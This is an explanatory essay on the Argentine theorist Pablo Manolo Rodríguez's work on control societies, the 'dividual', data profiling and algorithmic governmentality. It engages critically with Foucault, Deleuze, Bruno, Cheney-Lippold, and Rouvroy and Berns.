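# Pablo Manolo Rodríguez on algorithmic governmentality and control societies

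## What Rodríguez takes from Foucault and Deleuze

Pablo Manolo Rodríguez, who also publishes as Pablo Esteban Rodríguez, is an Argentine social theorist who studies how digital data and the life sciences have changed the way power works. He starts mostly from the work of two French philosophers. Michel Foucault (1926–1984) described how institutions such as the prison and the school shape the people inside them. Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995) argued in 1990 that a more continuous kind of power, which relied less on confining people, was taking over, and he called the result the control society. Rodríguez asks what had to change in the sciences before such a society could exist, and what becomes of the person who lives in it. His answer draws on genetics as well as computing, and many of its problems also arise there.

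Rodríguez's profile at CONICET, Argentina's national research council (*Rodriguez, Pablo Esteban*), lists a first degree in communication from the University of Buenos Aires (1998), a master's from Paris 1 (2004), a doctorate in social sciences (2009) and a research post at the Buenos Aires university's Gino Germani institute. He told Osorio and Polo, in *Interrogar el espíritu técnico del mundo* (2021), that the project goes back to 1994, when hardly anyone in Buenos Aires had a computer at home. An undergraduate reading list that year included a text on cybernetics, the postwar science of control and communication in animals and machines. He later studied in Paris under the political theorist Lucien Sfez, and his 2009 thesis became roughly half of his main book, *Las palabras en las cosas* (2019). The book also draws on a third philosopher, Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), who wrote about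 technical objects and how individuals come to exist. Marco Ferrari (2020), in a review with the same title as the book, counts Rodríguez among Simondon's leading interpreters in Spanish.

### Foucault's vocabulary

For Foucault, discipline is power that works on individual bodies in closed spaces. His symbol for it was the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a watchtower. A guard in the tower can see into any cell, but the prisoners cannot tell whether anyone is looking, so they behave as if someone were. Foucault found similar arrangements in barracks, hospitals, factories and schools. In *Episteme posmoderna y sociedades de control*, Rodríguez gives the example of the classroom, where the desks and blackboard are set out around the teacher's gaze.

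Biopolitics works on a whole population, through its health, births and deaths. In one of the cases from Foucault's 1978 lectures, smallpox, officials who favoured inoculation compared death rates by age and place and tried to lower the worst ones, without needing to watch each patient. Foucault called this approach "security". Rodríguez relies on Foucault's contrast between security and discipline. In discipline, authorities close off a space and prescribe every detail, whereas in security they let things run, study the regularities and then intervene to stimulate or limit them. The idea of a norm also changes. Under discipline, a pupil either fits the model or doesn't, but under security a death rate can always come down a little further, so there is always another adjustment to make.

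Governmentality is Foucault's wider term for ways of steering people's conduct without relying on legal commands, including how people steer themselves. For example, no law obliges anyone to follow a public health campaign, which succeeds when people start to monitor their own drinking or weight. In the 1978 lectures, Foucault called the target of such campaigns the "public", meaning the population considered in terms of its opinions, habits and fears.

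Subjectivation is the process by which a person becomes a subject in two senses, subject to others and tied to an identity of their own. Foucault's example was confession, in which the penitent submits to the confessor and, by putting desires into words, comes to hold them as a truth about themselves.

An episteme is the set of shared conditions that determine what can count as knowledge in a period. Eighteenth-century naturalists sorted plants and animals by their visible traits, while nineteenth-century biologists asked what keeps an organism alive, a question that had no place in the older science. Foucault saw parallel shifts in the study of wealth, which became economics, and of grammar, which became philology. In his account, a new object of knowledge appeared where life, labour and language met. This was "man", the being that lives, works and speaks, and also studies itself doing so.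 Foucault thought this figure could have an end because it had a beginning, and he closed *Les mots et les choses* (1966) with the image of man being erased like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea.

In Rodríguez's reading, Foucault had already noticed that discipline and "man" were giving way. In a 1969 lecture in Tunis, Foucault connected structural linguistics with information theory and observed that researchers in fields from molecular biology to sociology had begun to look for codes, senders and receivers. In 1978 he told a Japanese magazine that discipline was in crisis and that people had to think about a society without it. He did not develop either remark very far, but Deleuze took up both.

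### Deleuze's Postscript

Deleuze's *Post-scriptum sobre las sociedades de control* (2006), a Spanish edition of the 1990 text, starts from the institutions that Foucault described people passing through: family, school, barracks, factory, sometimes the hospital and possibly the prison. Deleuze thought all of these institutions would end sooner or later, whatever reforms ministers announced. Under discipline people started again at each institution, whereas under control they never finish anything. Training continues through working life, continuous assessment replaces the exam, and pay varies with merit. Deleuze compared discipline to a mould that gives a fixed shape, and control to one that keeps changing while the material is still inside it. He called this second process modulation, a term he took from Simondon.

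Identification also changes. Disciplinary societies identified each person by a signature, which marked out the individual, and by a number in a register, which gave that individual a place in the mass. Control societies use a password. Deleuze borrowed from his collaborator Félix Guattari the example of a city where people leave their flat, their street and their district with an electronic card that raises barriers, and where the card may fail on a given day or between certain hours. Such a city would not need walls to supervise people, even in the open air, because a computer registers where everyone is and grants or refuses passage.

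In such a setting, Deleuze wrote, individuals become "dividuals", and masses become samples, data, markets or "banks". The word "individual" originally meant something that cannot be divided. The dividual is whatever in a person can be divided and combined, such as data traces or cells, and that others can therefore handle apart from the whole. The access rights on the card and a stored blood sample are both dividual in this sense. Deleuze used the word for medicine as well as for computing, when he described doctors who look for potential patients and groups at risk before anyone is ill. He hardly defined it, but his medical use gives Rodríguez some warrant for treating cells and data together.

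Corbanezi, in *Societies of control*, treats the concept of control societies as Deleuze's own update of Foucault's work, and finds an early form of it in an earlier essay on *Discipline and Punish*. Radetich Filinich (2023) criticises Deleuze's reception of Foucault, holding that sovereign power, discipline and biopower have made up the general frame of modern societies from the seventeenth century until today. Foucault dated "security" to the eighteenth century, and it already adjusts, stays open and does without confinement, which raises the question of what Deleuze saw that was new.

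Rodríguez has worked on this question since at least 2008. *Qué son las sociedades de control?* (Rodríguez, 2008) surveyed others' work on the idea. A summary from the Universidad de Buenos Aires, under the same title, mentions English-language research on electronic surveillance, studies of "media justice" and recent Italian political philosophy. Rodríguez then answers the objection directly in *Episteme posmoderna*, arguing that Foucault and Deleuze were describing more or less the same movement, which Foucault located in the past and Deleuze in the future. That reading is generous to both and blurs the dates. Rodríguez (2010) is more careful in *¿Tiene sentido hablar de poshumanismo?*, accepting in a footnote that there was probably no clean passage from discipline to control, since disciplinary forms remain in force. In the same article, Rodríguez considers the Italian theorist Maurizio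 Lazzarato, who traced control back to the newspaper-reading "public" of the late nineteenth century, and replies that the technologies for acting on people at a distance, from radio to the mobile phone, multiplied only in the twentieth. The claim that survives is therefore one of degree, that new machines let an old technique of government reach nearly everyone, all the time.

In these articles, Rodríguez adds a link between the new power and new sciences, which *Episteme posmoderna* applies to four institutions. In schools, networks that move information have weakened the model of teaching as the transmission of knowledge. In workplaces, machines have taken over the transformation of materials, while service firms script their staff's gestures and phrases, much as Frederick Taylor timed movements on the factory floor. In psychiatry, drugs allow many patients to live outside the asylum under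 what Rodríguez calls open-air surveillance. The link is weakest for prisons. Rodríguez describes televised trials and a public appetite for punishment and tentatively connects them to research on "crime genes", but admits that the relation is less direct than in the other cases. This gap matters because Foucault modelled the other institutions on the prison. Rodríguez also concedes that Deleuze moves from a new episteme to a new form of power without much argument, and tries to supply the missing steps in the 512-page *Las palabras en las cosas*.

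### From statistics to algorithms

Rodríguez's title changes one word of Foucault's *Les mots et les choses* ("words and things", published in English as *The Order of Things*), replacing "and" with "in". In the modern episteme, human beings used language to represent a world of things. On Rodríguez's account, scientists and engineers after the Second World War came to treat language as something that operates inside things, such as a computer's programs or a cell's genes, without a human speaker. The concept of information made it possible to think this way, and Rodríguez calls the resulting order of knowledge the postmodern episteme.

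Following the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking, Rodríguez told Osorio and Polo that nineteenth-century statistics served as an auxiliary to other fields. Governments used it to count populations, physicists used it in thermodynamics, and biologists needed it to study evolution and heredity. Then, in Rodríguez's phrase, information comes out of it. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, defined information statistically, by how improbable a message is among those a source might have sent, regardless of what it means. If the symbols have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per symbol is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin yields one bit per toss, and a coin that nearly always lands heads yields almost nothing.

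Rodríguez also traces information theory to the theory of computability, which grew out of David Hilbert's questions about the foundations of mathematics. This link is looser than the interview suggests. Shannon's paper draws on telegraph engineering and probability, and computability was combined with information theory in the computer more than it was a source of it. The two did come together in cybernetics, though, and this is central to the book. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, held that information is neither matter nor energy, and the group around him looked for it in both living beings and machines. Rodríguez argues that if a machine could copy some operations of a brain, biologists could also describe an organism as if it were a machine that processes information.

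*La semiosis "social" de las biomoléculas* (Rodríguez, 2019) traces how molecular biologists came to treat heredity as information. In a 1943 lecture, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger proposed that chromosomes contain a "code-script" for an organism's whole future development, which he compared to a legal code and an executive power in one. He did not yet have the technical concept of information, and most biologists still thought that proteins carried heredity. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues identified DNA as the active substance. Francis Crick's "Central Dogma" then described heredity as a flow of information from DNA to RNA (transcription) and from RNA to proteins (translation). The code uses four chemical bases in groups of three, which gives 4³ = 64 "words". In the 1960s François Jacob and Jacques Monod used the concept of feedback, taken from cybernetics, to explain how a bacterium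 switches genes on and off. Until then, all this talk of codes and information could be called metaphor. But from 1973 laboratories could cut and recombine DNA, and a decade later they could copy any stretch of it, so researchers who treated the molecule as a text could also edit it.

Algorithms come last in the same history. Once engineers can turn any event into code and relate one coded system to another, ordinary social life becomes material for calculation. Rodríguez often quotes the psychologist Paul Watzlawick's maxim that one cannot not communicate, which meant that even silence carries a message between people. The maxim has a harsher sense on a platform, where users who edit their profiles also supply information to a system that compiles another profile of each of them, a set of traits correlated across many people and applied to one. The book's last chapters then turn to forms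 of power: control societies, a biopolitics of molecules, and what the Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns call algorithmic governmentality, which is governing by collecting data, correlating it and acting on behaviour before it happens.

Rodríguez told Osorio and Polo that "man" was the point where life, labour and language met, and that these now combine in pairs without passing through the human being. Genetics joins life to language, and the programmed factory joins language to labour. (The obvious candidate for joining life to labour is biotechnology, where firms own and sell the activity of cells.) Rodríguez calls what replaces man the "machinic", which no more means a particular computer than Foucault's "man" meant a particular person. In another review with the book's title, Jimmy Ortiz Palacios (2019) writes that the role of representing, which once belonged to man,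 now belongs to genes, lymphocytes and neurons. The review also describes how this affects subjectivation. People track their heart rate and kilometres, and take genetic tests on behalf of children not yet born. Rodríguez compares this with a Stoic exercise in which a person meditated on future misfortunes in order to bear them, and says that risk and prevention have replaced the meditation.

Ortiz Palacios admires the book without reservation. Two other reviews are more useful because they disagree, without knowing it, about how Rodríguez handles the breaks between Foucault's epistemes. These follow one another abruptly, and readers have long complained that Foucault never explains how one turns into the next. Juan Manuel Heredia (2020), in a review that also takes the book's title, praises Rodríguez for answering this complaint with the long history of statistics, which connects the epistemes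 on either side of a break. Ferrari objects to this continuity because Foucault's method, which he called archaeology, has no room for it. Rodríguez notes the difficulty and moves on. Ferrari seems right about the method, but the interview contains a fair reply. Rodríguez says there that nobody gets from Darwin to molecular biology by following statistics alone; one has to look at the whole network of concepts around it. On that view, a new episteme combines older elements in a new way, which is a weaker claim than Foucault's and easier to defend.

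### One episteme for genes and computers?

The book's argument depends on a real connection between genetics and computing. If the two fields only share some words, then "dividual", which covers both cells and data traces, may be one word for two unrelated things. The best evidence against the connection is in Rodríguez's own article on biomolecules, published the same year as the book, which examines the failures of the code metaphor in some detail.

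Some of these failures concern language. Genetic "messages" have no speaker or hearer, and sixty-four fixed words make a poor lexicon. Umberto Eco, the Italian semiotician, pointed out that DNA, RNA and proteins relate through material action and reaction, so if they form a code, the laws of signs coincide with the laws of nature. Other failures concern the one-way flow from DNA to protein. In 1970 researchers described an enzyme that makes DNA from RNA. Prions, the proteins behind mad cow disease, can be active without any nucleic acid. Proteins called histones affect how DNA copies itself, and the state of the cell affects which genes it uses. Rodríguez perhaps overstates the damage to Crick, who claimed only that information cannot get out again once it has passed into protein. The 1970 enzyme doesn't contradict that, and a prion passes on a way of folding, not a sequence. The larger point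 still holds, because what a protein does depends on its three-dimensional shape and its surroundings, and a string of letters is a partial guide to either.

Rodríguez responds by suggesting a different model, in which biomolecules are a kind of society. He draws on the Argentine semiotician Eliseo Verón, who studied meaning as something that people produce in social exchange, where every interpretation gives rise to further ones. Rodríguez puts "social" in quotation marks in the title as a sign of caution. He even predicts that comparing the genetic code to computer systems may come to look as doubtful as comparing it to a text, because nobody knows how a machine could give meaning to the information it holds. This prediction seems to be in some tension with the book.

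Rodríguez could reply in two ways. The first, which he gives in his interview with Osorio and Polo, is that his thesis is about what biologists say. "I'm not saying that biomolecules communicate," he tells them, attributing that claim to the science that studies biomolecules. An episteme can organise research for decades around a metaphor that later proves too narrow, and the shared vocabulary of the years from 1940 to 1970 is well documented. The second reply is that biologists who no longer treat the genome as a text still draw on computing. One of the studies that Rodríguez cites predicts how a whole genome will fold from chemical marks along it, and its title still says that the marks "encode" the architecture.

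Together, the two replies support a single episteme at the level of concepts and tools, but not at the level of mechanism. A protein must fold properly to work, whereas a profile works if the correlation predicts a click, whatever is going on inside the person who clicks. Ferrari's main criticism is similar. He asks for a more epistemological approach that could consider the unity of the sciences while keeping what is singular in each, and he mentions biologists and philosophers of the brain who used cybernetic terms for years and then broke with them. Rodríguez had an answer to such objections as early as 2010. He argued that the simple one-way code was a first stage, followed by open systems in which noise can create order. But an episteme that includes the code, the criticism of the code and whatever replaces it is difficult to refute.

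Rodríguez cares about the matter for political reasons, as the example of patents shows. If DNA controls development, a company can sequence it, claim a stretch and charge for its use. If DNA is itself regulated by the cell and its environment, an owner would have to appropriate something like an ecosystem. The choice between biological theories therefore favours or hinders a form of property. Yet Rodríguez tells Osorio and Polo that companies understood this long ago and now patent processes, such as an enzyme or a module of activity, so better biology did not weaken their control. Rodríguez argues similarly that the definition of data Google uses is older than Google, and that a state-owned Google that kept it would change very little.

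## The dividual: how profiles and biological data help to make a self

In *Espetáculo do Dividual* ("Spectacle of the Dividual"), Rodríguez (2015) applied Deleuze's term "dividual" to social networks. He begins with the German sociologist Georg Simmel's 1903 remark that people in big cities meet rarely and briefly, so they feel tempted to show a sharper and more compact version of their personality than old friends would need. Rodríguez thinks that users of Facebook and Twitter do the same, and that this complicates the study of surveillance. Foucault had contrasted the panopticon with the ancient spectacle, in which many people watched a few. On a social network, the same people perform, watch one another and leave a record.

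### The profile as a self

Rodríguez found no established theory of how such users become subjects, so he assembled what he calls a conceptual jigsaw, mainly from three accounts of the self.

The American sociologist Erving Goffman described everyday life as theatre, in which people play characters for one another. If a performance convinces the audience, they credit the performer with a self, which Goffman considered a product of the scene and not its cause. The mask shows the person the performer is trying to be, so it doesn't hide a truer face.

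In lectures from 1982, Foucault spoke of "technologies of the self", exercises that people carry out on their own bodies, thoughts and conduct, alone or with help, to reach a state such as purity, wisdom or happiness. His examples include ancient Greeks who wrote in order to know themselves.

Rodríguez drew on his former teacher Lucien Sfez for the machine's role in making a self. In a 1988 book, before the Web existed, Sfez argued that people had learned from cybernetics and systems theory to think in terms of networks, paradox, simulation and interactivity. Citing Sherry Turkle's work on computer users, he added that people were already remodelling themselves in their exchanges with computers.

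Together, the three theories describe someone who works on themselves by performing for others through a machine that responds. Foucault's theory fits least well, because an ancient writer practised in order to become wiser, whereas someone who changes a profile photo may not be trying to change themselves.

Rodríguez calls the profile the self of the dividual because it is where users put an identity together. In disciplinary societies, people could suppose that an identity belonged to one person with one body. On a network, users make one from many small choices, such as photos, tastes, links and calls to join a march, and they can change it the next day. The Brazilian surveillance scholar Fernanda Bruno, whose work Rodríguez uses throughout, describes this as a provisional "effect of identity", which depends on how well the profile performs, not on whether it is true.

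Bruno also uses "profile" for the set of correlated traits that a system, rather than the user, compiles. Rodríguez moves quickly from this sense to the other, although a self-portrait differs from a statistical estimate, and a user can be proud of the first without knowing that the second exists. In his account, the two are connected because the same activity produces both.

### Display and surveillance as one process

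Bruno calls this kind of surveillance "distributed and immanent". It is distributed because it has many points of observation across a network, unlike a system of security cameras, which is still modelled on a central eye. It is immanent because it is part of the network's ordinary operation rather than imposed later by a separate apparatus, so a user who posts a photo also files it in the same act.

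Rodríguez argues that social networks reverse the effect of Foucault's panopticon. Prisoners who learned to watch themselves acquired an inner life, a "soul" to examine and correct. Users of social networks share their self-watching with others, and their inner life becomes little more than the added value of what they show. He concludes that people have changed what they treat as private, so surveillance on these networks is not simply another invasion of privacy.

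Rodríguez's main example is Facebook's real-name rule. The company's help pages told members to use the name they used in real life, so that everyone would know whom they were connected to. He finds this paradoxical, because members exist on the site as profiles that keep changing, and Facebook has no police power to make them comply. But the rule makes sense given Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about Facebook's part in the surveillance system of the US National Security Agency (NSA). A real name links the changing profile to a person with identity papers, whom a state or a company can then reach.

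The Snowden documents support only part of this argument. Cheney-Lippold (2016) explains in *Jus Algoritmi* that the NSA took material from the servers of companies such as Facebook and Google under a programme called PRISM, and also copied traffic as it passed along fibre-optic cables. Both methods caught emails and other private messages, which nobody had put on display. Recording is built into both public profiles and private messages. The wish to be seen may explain why the profiles contain so much, but it can't explain how an agency comes to hold a private email.

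### A composition of individual and dividual

In 2015 Rodríguez mostly accepted Deleuze's contrast between the disciplinary individual and the dividual of control. In *The Dividual*, published in *Theory, Culture & Society*, Bruno and Rodríguez (2021) find this contrast too sharp. They argue that the two coexist, with tensions, in a "composition", and that the dividual has not replaced, split or copied the individual. Rodríguez had called the real-name rule a paradox, but on this view it is a symptom of the composition, since platforms want one civil identity from each user and also an endless supply of fragments.

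Much of their case is historical. In *Human, All Too Human* (1878), Friedrich Nietzsche described a soldier who wants to die for his victorious country and a mother who gives her child the sleep and food that she denies herself. Nietzsche thought each of them loves one part of themselves, such as an idea or a child, more than another part, and sacrifices the less loved part for it. He wrote that in morality people treat themselves as a *dividuum*, not an *individuum*. Sigmund Freud later argued that the ego is not master in its own house. Both writers were describing Europeans at a time when, on Foucault's account, disciplinary institutions were producing individuals.

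Anthropologists went further and questioned whether everyone thinks of persons as individuals. Marilyn Strathern wrote that Melanesians conceive of persons "as dividually as they are individually". In this view, a person is a composite of the relationships that produced them and carries a whole social life within. Meyer Fortes had earlier described how the Tallensi, in what is now Ghana, become persons through their community and join a line of ancestors when they die.

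Foucault never used the word "dividual", but he wrote about "dividing practices", which separate the mad from the sane and the sick from the healthy, or set a subject against itself. Bruno and Rodríguez take this to mean that institutions were dividing people in the process of making them individuals.

To illustrate the result, they borrow three drawings by Paul Klee that the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou had used for the same purpose. Klee drew a dancer with one continuous line, so removing any piece destroys the figure. He also drew a pattern of repeated lines, like a tapestry, which keeps its motif wherever someone cuts it. In *Grid Dance* (1935) he combined the two. The drawings make the idea of a composition easier to grasp, but they aren't evidence for it.

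The historical cases count against the belief that people were solid individuals until computers broke them up. They show less about the dividual in Deleuze's sense. Nietzsche and Freud describe conflicts within one person, Strathern describes relationships, and Foucault describes what institutions do. None of these cases involves storing a part of a person and combining it with parts of strangers. The present offers better evidence that the individual and the dividual coexist, because courts, banks and states still hold one named person responsible, and a platform needs somebody to accept its terms. The Austrian philosopher Gerald Raunig, whom Bruno and Rodríguez quote, says that Strathern distinguishes two perspectives on persons rather than two kinds of being. That seems the most defensible version of the claim that the two coexist.

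### One profile, step by step

An invented example, close to one that Rouvroy and Berns use, shows how such a composition works. A woman in Buenos Aires is looking for a flight to Rio de Janeiro. She compares prices on three sites, returns twice to the same date and likes a friend's photo of a beach. Each of these actions leaves a trace that is trivial on its own.

The travel site's software then compares her traces with other people's. Suppose that 1,000 earlier visitors behaved in much the same way and that 300 of them bought a ticket within a day, against 50 in every 1,000 visitors overall. People who search like this are therefore six times as likely as the average visitor to buy soon. The site now treats this 30 percent as a trait of hers, although each earlier visitor either bought a ticket or didn't. It doesn't need to understand her, and as Bruno and Rodríguez point out, the main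 aim of such a profile is to act on people who are similar.

The site then shows her a personalised offer with a slightly higher price and a warning that few seats remain. If she hurries to buy, the software counts her purchase as further evidence for the pattern, although the warning helped to produce it. If she closes the page, the software records that as a new trace. Either way, the site revises her profile and its estimate for the next person who searches as she did. Bruno and Rodríguez call such predictions performative because they influence the behaviour they anticipate.

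The individual is present throughout. One woman owns the bank card, owes the money and must show a passport at the gate. Later she may post a beach photo of herself and let only close friends see it. Bruno and Rodríguez describe this kind of intimacy as layers that people share to different degrees with different audiences. But the platform's algorithm also affects how many of her friends see the photo, so she does not fully control even the profile she edits herself.

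### The 51 percent foreigner

Bruno and Rodríguez illustrate the instability of data-based identity with an example from a 2017 book by John Cheney-Lippold. The NSA could lawfully watch foreigners abroad much more freely than Americans, but an internet address doesn't show a user's citizenship. According to the book, the agency therefore inferred from people's data whether they were foreign, and could watch anyone it rated at least "51 percent foreigner". The same user might be classed as a citizen one day and a foreigner the next.

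Countries traditionally grant citizenship by blood (*jus sanguinis*) or by birthplace (*jus soli*). In an earlier article, Cheney-Lippold calls the NSA's method *jus algoritmi*. Leaked procedures from 2009 listed signs of foreignness, such as being in contact with someone associated with a foreign power or territory, or appearing in that person's address book. Another leaked document mentioned the language of emails and calls. The agency only had to reasonably believe that the contact was foreign, so it could base one uncertain judgment on another.

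The article also words this differently, quoting a *Washington Post* report that analysts chose search terms to produce "at least 51 percent confidence" in a target's foreignness. The percentage measures confidence that someone is foreign, not how foreign they are. Cheney-Lippold blurs this distinction by writing that such a user is a foreigner and a citizen at the same time, and Bruno and Rodríguez repeat the more dramatic version.

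Even the threshold is doubtful. PCLOB, the US government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, examined the programme in 2014 and confirmed the government's statement that the decision was not a "51% to 49% test". An analyst had to check several sources, weigh all the circumstances and resolve any conflict between them, and two senior analysts then reviewed the request. The Justice Department looked at a year of decisions and found that 0.4 percent had targeted someone who was American or was in the United States. (It counted the mistakes that the NSA later noticed, so the true figure could be higher.)

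This removes the running score, but part of the argument still holds. PCLOB also found that analysts had to cite documents for a target's location but did not separately record why they thought the target wasn't American. They generally relied on the same information for both. Cheney-Lippold reports that under the 2009 procedures, the NSA treated a person whose location was unknown as foreign unless they were positively identified as American or there was reason to believe they were. An American abroad could therefore have a valid passport and still count as a foreigner in the NSA's files. This is a composition of individual and dividual that doesn't depend on a percentage.

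The NSA case is less useful for showing how a profile helps to make a self. The woman buying a ticket could at least respond to the offer, but the NSA's targets, as Cheney-Lippold stresses, received no feedback about how it had classified them. In Foucault's terms, they were subject to someone else's power without becoming tied to an identity of their own. The artist James Bridle provided such feedback with *Citizen Ex*, a browser extension based on Cheney-Lippold's research. Its users can see their classification and react to it, which the NSA's secrecy prevented. A user who visits Google from Michigan is classified as 100 percent American, and a further visit to the German magazine *Der Spiegel* changes the result to 75 percent American and 25 percent German.

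### Cells, genomes and mortgages

Bruno and Rodríguez extend the concept to biology, and this again raises doubts about treating genes and computers together. Their biological dividual is living material that comes from a body but exists outside it, such as stem cells in a biobank, frozen embryos or laboratory-grown tissue. People who store cells have to think of part of their body as something to manage, which Bruno and Rodríguez call a "bio-technology of the self". Health trackers combine the biological and digital cases. For example, a watch turns a walk into data, and the wearer reads the figures and walks further the next day.

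They also include finance, following the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai's analysis of the 2007–8 crisis. An American house remained physically whole while financiers turned its mortgage into an asset, combined that asset with others into a security, and sold further contracts based on the security. Appadurai describes the modern financial subject as endlessly divisible and recombinable through scores, ratings and profiles, most of which the consumer never sees.

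Calling all these cases "dividual" makes them seem more alike than they are. In the flight example, a company separated a person's data from her, combined them with other people's and used the result to act on her. In the same way, a laboratory interprets someone's DNA by comparing it with other people's, and the result may change how that person lives. But the result can also reveal something about a sister who never gave a sample, so genomic data are perhaps a clearer case of the dividual than a list of clicks.

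A stored stem cell fits the idea of the dividual only in part. A clinic can separate it from the body and put it to use, but its value depends on what the cell can do and whether a patient's body will accept it, not on correlation with strangers' cells. The financial example contains two cases. A borrower's credit score is a profile in the full sense, whereas a mortgage derivative divides up a contract. An investor can trade the derivative without any interest in the borrower's habits, even though the borrower may later lose the house.

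Bruno and Rodríguez partly allow for this when they describe the dividual as "a myriad of relationships" and not a new realm of subjectivity. The word covers all these cases to some degree if it names an operation in which someone detaches a part, recombines it and then uses it to affect a person. But the cases work differently, just as genes and computers do despite their shared episteme.

### Confession and self-dissection

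The composition of the dividual also leaves open what it is like to live as one. Ballestrin, a doctoral fellow at the Gino Germani institute, where Rodríguez also works, takes up this question for Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in *Deseo, confesión, autodisección* ("Desire, Confession, Self-Dissection", 2024). Ballestrin starts from the puzzle that platforms steer people by processing fragments of behaviour below the level of awareness, yet users feel in control and put great effort into showing who they are.

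Ballestrin answers that users want to take part, and that their participation takes the form of a confession. Foucault listed four features of confession in lectures he gave in 1981. Speakers make some sacrifice in breaking their silence, commit themselves to being what they say they are, place themselves in another person's power, and change their relation to themselves. On this account, a declaration of love is a confession only if the other person is free to accept it, laugh or slap the speaker. Ballestrin finds all four features in posting. Users choose to reveal themselves, but then depend on the reactions of others, of which silence may be the harshest.

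Ballestrin then returns to Nietzsche's *dividuum* through Raunig, who connects it with Jesus's instruction in the Sermon on the Mount to cut off the hand that leads one into sin. In Ballestrin's example, someone about to post a picture wonders whether to appear as a committed activist, a person of taste or a carefree joker, and has to favour one. Ballestrin calls this "self-dissection", a form of violence against oneself. Ballestrin also draws on Rodríguez's comparison of the recommendation algorithm to a "digital pastor", from which people expect a better knowledge of their own lives. On this account, the user confesses to an audience of followers and looks to a machine for guidance.

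This account is hard to reconcile with Rodríguez's 2015 article, where he followed Bruno in holding that profiles aren't judged as true or false, whereas a person who confesses is committed to the truth of what they say. Both descriptions probably fit some posts. A user who announces an illness is confessing in Foucault's sense, but one who picks the most flattering of six selfies is closer to Goffman's performer. Ballestrin acknowledges that people also share jokes, memes and slogans, but treats the call to show oneself as coming before all of these. The claim of violence is harder to accept, because the mother in Nietzsche's example gives up her sleep and her health, and people choosing between two photographs rarely give up anything comparable.

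Ballestrin disagrees with Bruno about guilt. Bruno associated it with disciplinary societies, in which people judged themselves inwardly, and thought that self-esteem mattered more once people began to build a self in front of others. Ballestrin worries that researchers who follow Bruno will overlook the suffering involved, such as the remorse people feel over a post that too few others liked. That feeling sounds more like shame than guilt, since the user has failed in front of an audience without doing anything wrong. If so, guilt may have declined, as Bruno thought, even though people still suffer, as Ballestrin says. Ballestrin's article is entirely theoretical, but it proposes that empirical researchers look for guilt and bad conscience. They could start by interviewing people about posts they drafted and then deleted.

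## Algorithmic governmentality: does profiling stop people from becoming subjects?

In *Gobernabilidad algorítmica y perspectivas de emancipación* (2018, first published in French in 2013), Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns describe a form of government that works on data and on people's surroundings, and can mostly ignore what people think of themselves. They doubt that profiling needs people to think about who they are, as a user does when regretting a post that too few people liked. They conclude that chances to become a subject are growing scarce. In 2021, Bruno and Rodríguez accepted much of their description of power but disputed that conclusion.

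### Going round the person

The process starts with the automatic collection of unsorted data. States collect data for security, companies for marketing and scientists for research, and people add more through social networks. Rouvroy and Berns think it matters that people abandon most of these data instead of handing them over, because this leaves no theft to resist. A purchase or a journey seems too trivial to guard, and it means little once a system has taken it out of context.

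Software then looks for correlations. Statisticians traditionally started with a hypothesis and tested it, whereas data mining generates hypotheses from the data. Its results therefore seem to come straight from reality, but Rouvroy and Berns write that the machines reflect their designers' expectations and that algorithmic government creates a reality as much as it records one. They also think politics consists partly in refusing to act on correlations alone. For instance, an insurer that could price every customer's risk exactly would undo the risk-sharing that defines insurance.

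The last step is to anticipate what individuals will do and act on it, increasingly by changing their surroundings instead of giving them orders. In Rouvroy and Berns's own version of the flight search, a ticket from Brussels to Pisa goes from 180 to 230 euros in half an hour because the site has classed the person as a "captive traveller". In their account, the aim is to trigger a purchase before the person has formed a wish they could put into words.

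At every step the system deals with what Rouvroy and Berns call a "statistical double", and the individual person hardly matters. The data are infra-individual, because a click is much less than a person, and the profiles are supra-individual, because they are patterns across many people.

Older forms of power gave people norms they could defy or differ from. A law is public before anyone breaks it, and a person can disobey it and take the punishment. The "average man" of the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet matched no real person, so anyone could define themselves by how they differed from him. But nobody announces a profile's norms beforehand, and they change with the behaviour they apply to. Errors don't disturb the system, which uses them to refine its model. When the target is fraud or terrorism, a false alarm doesn't count as a failure, since the goal is to miss no true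 case.

This is why Rouvroy and Berns call the occasions for subjectivation "rarefied". To become a subject, a person needs a moment of hesitation, criticism or refusal in which to account for who they are, and profiling keeps postponing that moment. But Rouvroy and Berns reject the idea of "de-subjectivation" as false. They grant that social networks produce "hyper-subjects", for whom making a self has become a reason to live, and that automated surroundings might free people's minds for better things. Elsewhere they write, less carefully, that algorithmic governmentality produces no subjectivation at all. The two statements are compatible if the second concerns only the profiling, which doesn't use the selves people make on a platform.

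The flight example slightly weakens their argument, though. They add that a traveller who switches to a computer with a different internet address will find the old price again. Anyone who does this has guessed that a double exists and is trying to get around it, which is a relation of a sort. But this takes suspicion and some technical knowledge, and other travellers pay fifty euros more.

### What Simondon adds

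Rouvroy and Berns use the work of Gilbert Simondon to explain what people lose. Simondon started from the process that produces individuals, which he called individuation, and thought philosophers were wrong to start from finished individuals. One of his main examples was the crystal. A solution can hold more dissolved material than it can keep permanently. It looks stable, but a tiny seed can make it crystallise layer by layer. Simondon called such a solution "metastable", and he called the reality that precedes the individual, with its unused potential, "pre-individual". Individuation produces both the crystal and the changed solution around it, so an individual always comes with a milieu.

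People never finish individuating. Rantala and Muilu (2023) explain in *Simondon, Control and the Digital Domain* that each person keeps a reserve of pre-individual potential and goes on resolving the tensions that come with it. When a problem is too large for one person, people have to pool their potentials, and they change in the process. Simondon called this relation "transindividual". Rantala and Muilu's example is organising global communication through the internet. They contrast transindividual relations with rigid economic ones, in which the parties need not change.

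Rouvroy and Berns conclude that a government that targets relations instead of individuals does not fit this philosophy, though they take the resemblance seriously. For Simondon, something new arises only where two things fail to match. Our two eyes, for example, receive slightly different images, and we resolve the difference by seeing depth. Rouvroy and Berns argue that profiling removes such mismatches, because it treats a correlation as a settled fact and reduces what could happen to what probably will. They add that it gives each person several profiles, such as potential buyer, borrower or patient, but that these all refer back to the same person's supposed desires and risks and bring in no one else. Rouvroy and Berns therefore put little hope in treating personal data as private property. They want to protect what they call "the common", a place where people have to address one another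 because they differ.

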